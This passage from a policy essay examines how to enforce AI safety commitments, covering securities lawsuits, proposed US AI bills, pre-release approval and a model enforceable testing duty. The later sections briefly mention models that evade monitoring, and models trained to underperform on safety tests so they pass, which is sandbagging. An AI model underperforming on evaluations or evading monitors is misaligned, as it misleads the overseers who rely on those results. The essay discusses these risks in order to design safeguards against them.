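When a company lists its shares in the United States, investors gain stronger rights to sue over false statements. If the share sale documents contain a significant falsehood, the company can be liable even if it made an honest mistake. For later statements, investors must show that the company lied or was reckless, and that they lost money as a result. These losses can be much larger than a regulator's fine. If a company worth $500 billion admitted that it had skipped promised safety tests and its shares fell by 4 per cent, investors would lose $20 billion.

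In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that its models' autonomy could increase the potential for harm, as Duball recounts. Such warnings inform investors but also protect the company, because investors cannot easily complain about a risk it disclosed. Courts also tend to dismiss suits over vague statements such as "we are committed to safety", so a listed company's lawyers have good reason to replace precise promises with vague ones.

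A more basic limitation is that securities law protects shareholders rather than the public. If a company skips a test to release its model early and the share price rises, investors have lost nothing and have no reason to sue, however dangerous the release is to everyone else.

### Government approval before release

Lawsuits and fines usually come after the harm. A government can instead require a company to show that a product is safe before selling it, as regulators do with new medicines.

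In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals to regulate AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a Transformer article published that month. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | Notable terms |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised), Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards, though the government could still block a dangerous model |
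| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for models' unintended actions against outsiders; power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

The bills differ in what happens if the government does nothing. Under an approval system, a model stays off the market until officials approve it, so a slow or understaffed regulator delays safe models. Under a system that only lets officials block a model, the company can release it unless officials find a problem in time, so a slow or understaffed regulator lets dangerous models through.

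Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face hack, because OpenAI had not released the models involved. A company could also avoid seeking approval by keeping its most powerful model in-house, where the model might help build its successor. The evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act could see what was happening before a release, although most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

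Evaluators will often know less about a model than its developer does. American aviation regulators had a similar shortage of expertise, so they let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Boeing later admitted that employees had deceived the regulator about the plane's flight-control software. The same few experts also move between companies, governments and research groups. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one member of its writing group has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's emergency services office, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. A regulator needs to hire such people, pay them well enough to stay, and bar them from judging recent employers.

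Companies also warn that waiting for approval would let foreign competitors overtake them. In a 45-day review, the period in Senator Warner's blocked bill, a developer would lose its lead only if a rival outside the rule was less than 45 days behind. Part of the review could also run while the company finished its own tests. The objection is stronger against an open-ended delay, or a limit on how fast capabilities may grow. A country can apply its rules to foreign companies that sell there, as the European Union does, but it will struggle to stop people from downloading a model that a foreign developer has published for anyone to use.

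### Rewriting a pledge to test models

Suppose a company promises, "We will test our models for dangerous abilities before release." Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment specify its goal and what evidence would show that the company had met it, but this pledge specifies neither. The version below draws on the laws and bills already described, and its numbers are only illustrative.

| | The pledge | An enforceable duty |
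|---|---|---|
| Who and what it covers | "Our models" | Every new model from a developer with revenue above $500 million, if it passes a short screening test of ability |
| Standard | None | With its safeguards on, the model breaks into a simulated company network in no more than 5 of 100 attempts |
| Evidence | None | Complete records of every attempt, including any the company stopped or repeated |
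| Checker | The company | A licensed evaluator that the regulator assigns and pays from a levy on all developers |
| Deadline | "Before release" | 45 days before release, or before the model gets internet access inside the company; the regulator has 30 days to decide |
| Penalty | None | An order to keep the model offline until it passes, and a fine of up to 3% of worldwide revenue for ignoring the duty |

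A real rule would need similar standards for biological weapons and for models that evade monitoring. The number of attempts matters because a model may succeed only occasionally. Suppose a model can break in one time in ten. If the rule allowed 5 successes in 100 attempts, the model would pass by luck only about 6 per cent of the time. If the rule allowed 1 success in 20 attempts, the same rate, it would pass about 39 per cent of the time. A company that could take the shorter test three times and report its best result would have a 77 per cent chance of passing, so the evaluator needs records of every attempt.

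The fine has to be large enough to make breaking the rule unprofitable. Suppose releasing a model early would earn a company $500 million, and the regulator has an even chance of discovering the breach. A $1 million fine would cost the company $500,000 on average, so it would gain by breaking the rule. A fine of 3 per cent of $50 billion, or $1.5 billion, would cost it $750 million on average, so it would do better to wait. The order to keep the model offline would also remove the profit. The company could appeal to a court, but the model would stay offline until the court decided.

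The company could still try to get round this duty by training the model to do badly on the network test without making it safer, or by dividing one large improvement into several small updates that each avoid the screening test. The regulator would therefore need to keep some tests secret, replace them at least once a year, and compare each model with the last one it reviewed rather than with the previous update. The regulator could do all this without a new law, which also helps keep the rule up to date.

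Unlike SB 53, this duty would not reward a company for promising less, because the regulator would set the standard. But companies would have a reason to lobby the regulator for easy tests, and officials who depended on the companies for technical advice might agree. If the regulator published the tests after retiring them, outside researchers could judge whether they had been too easy.
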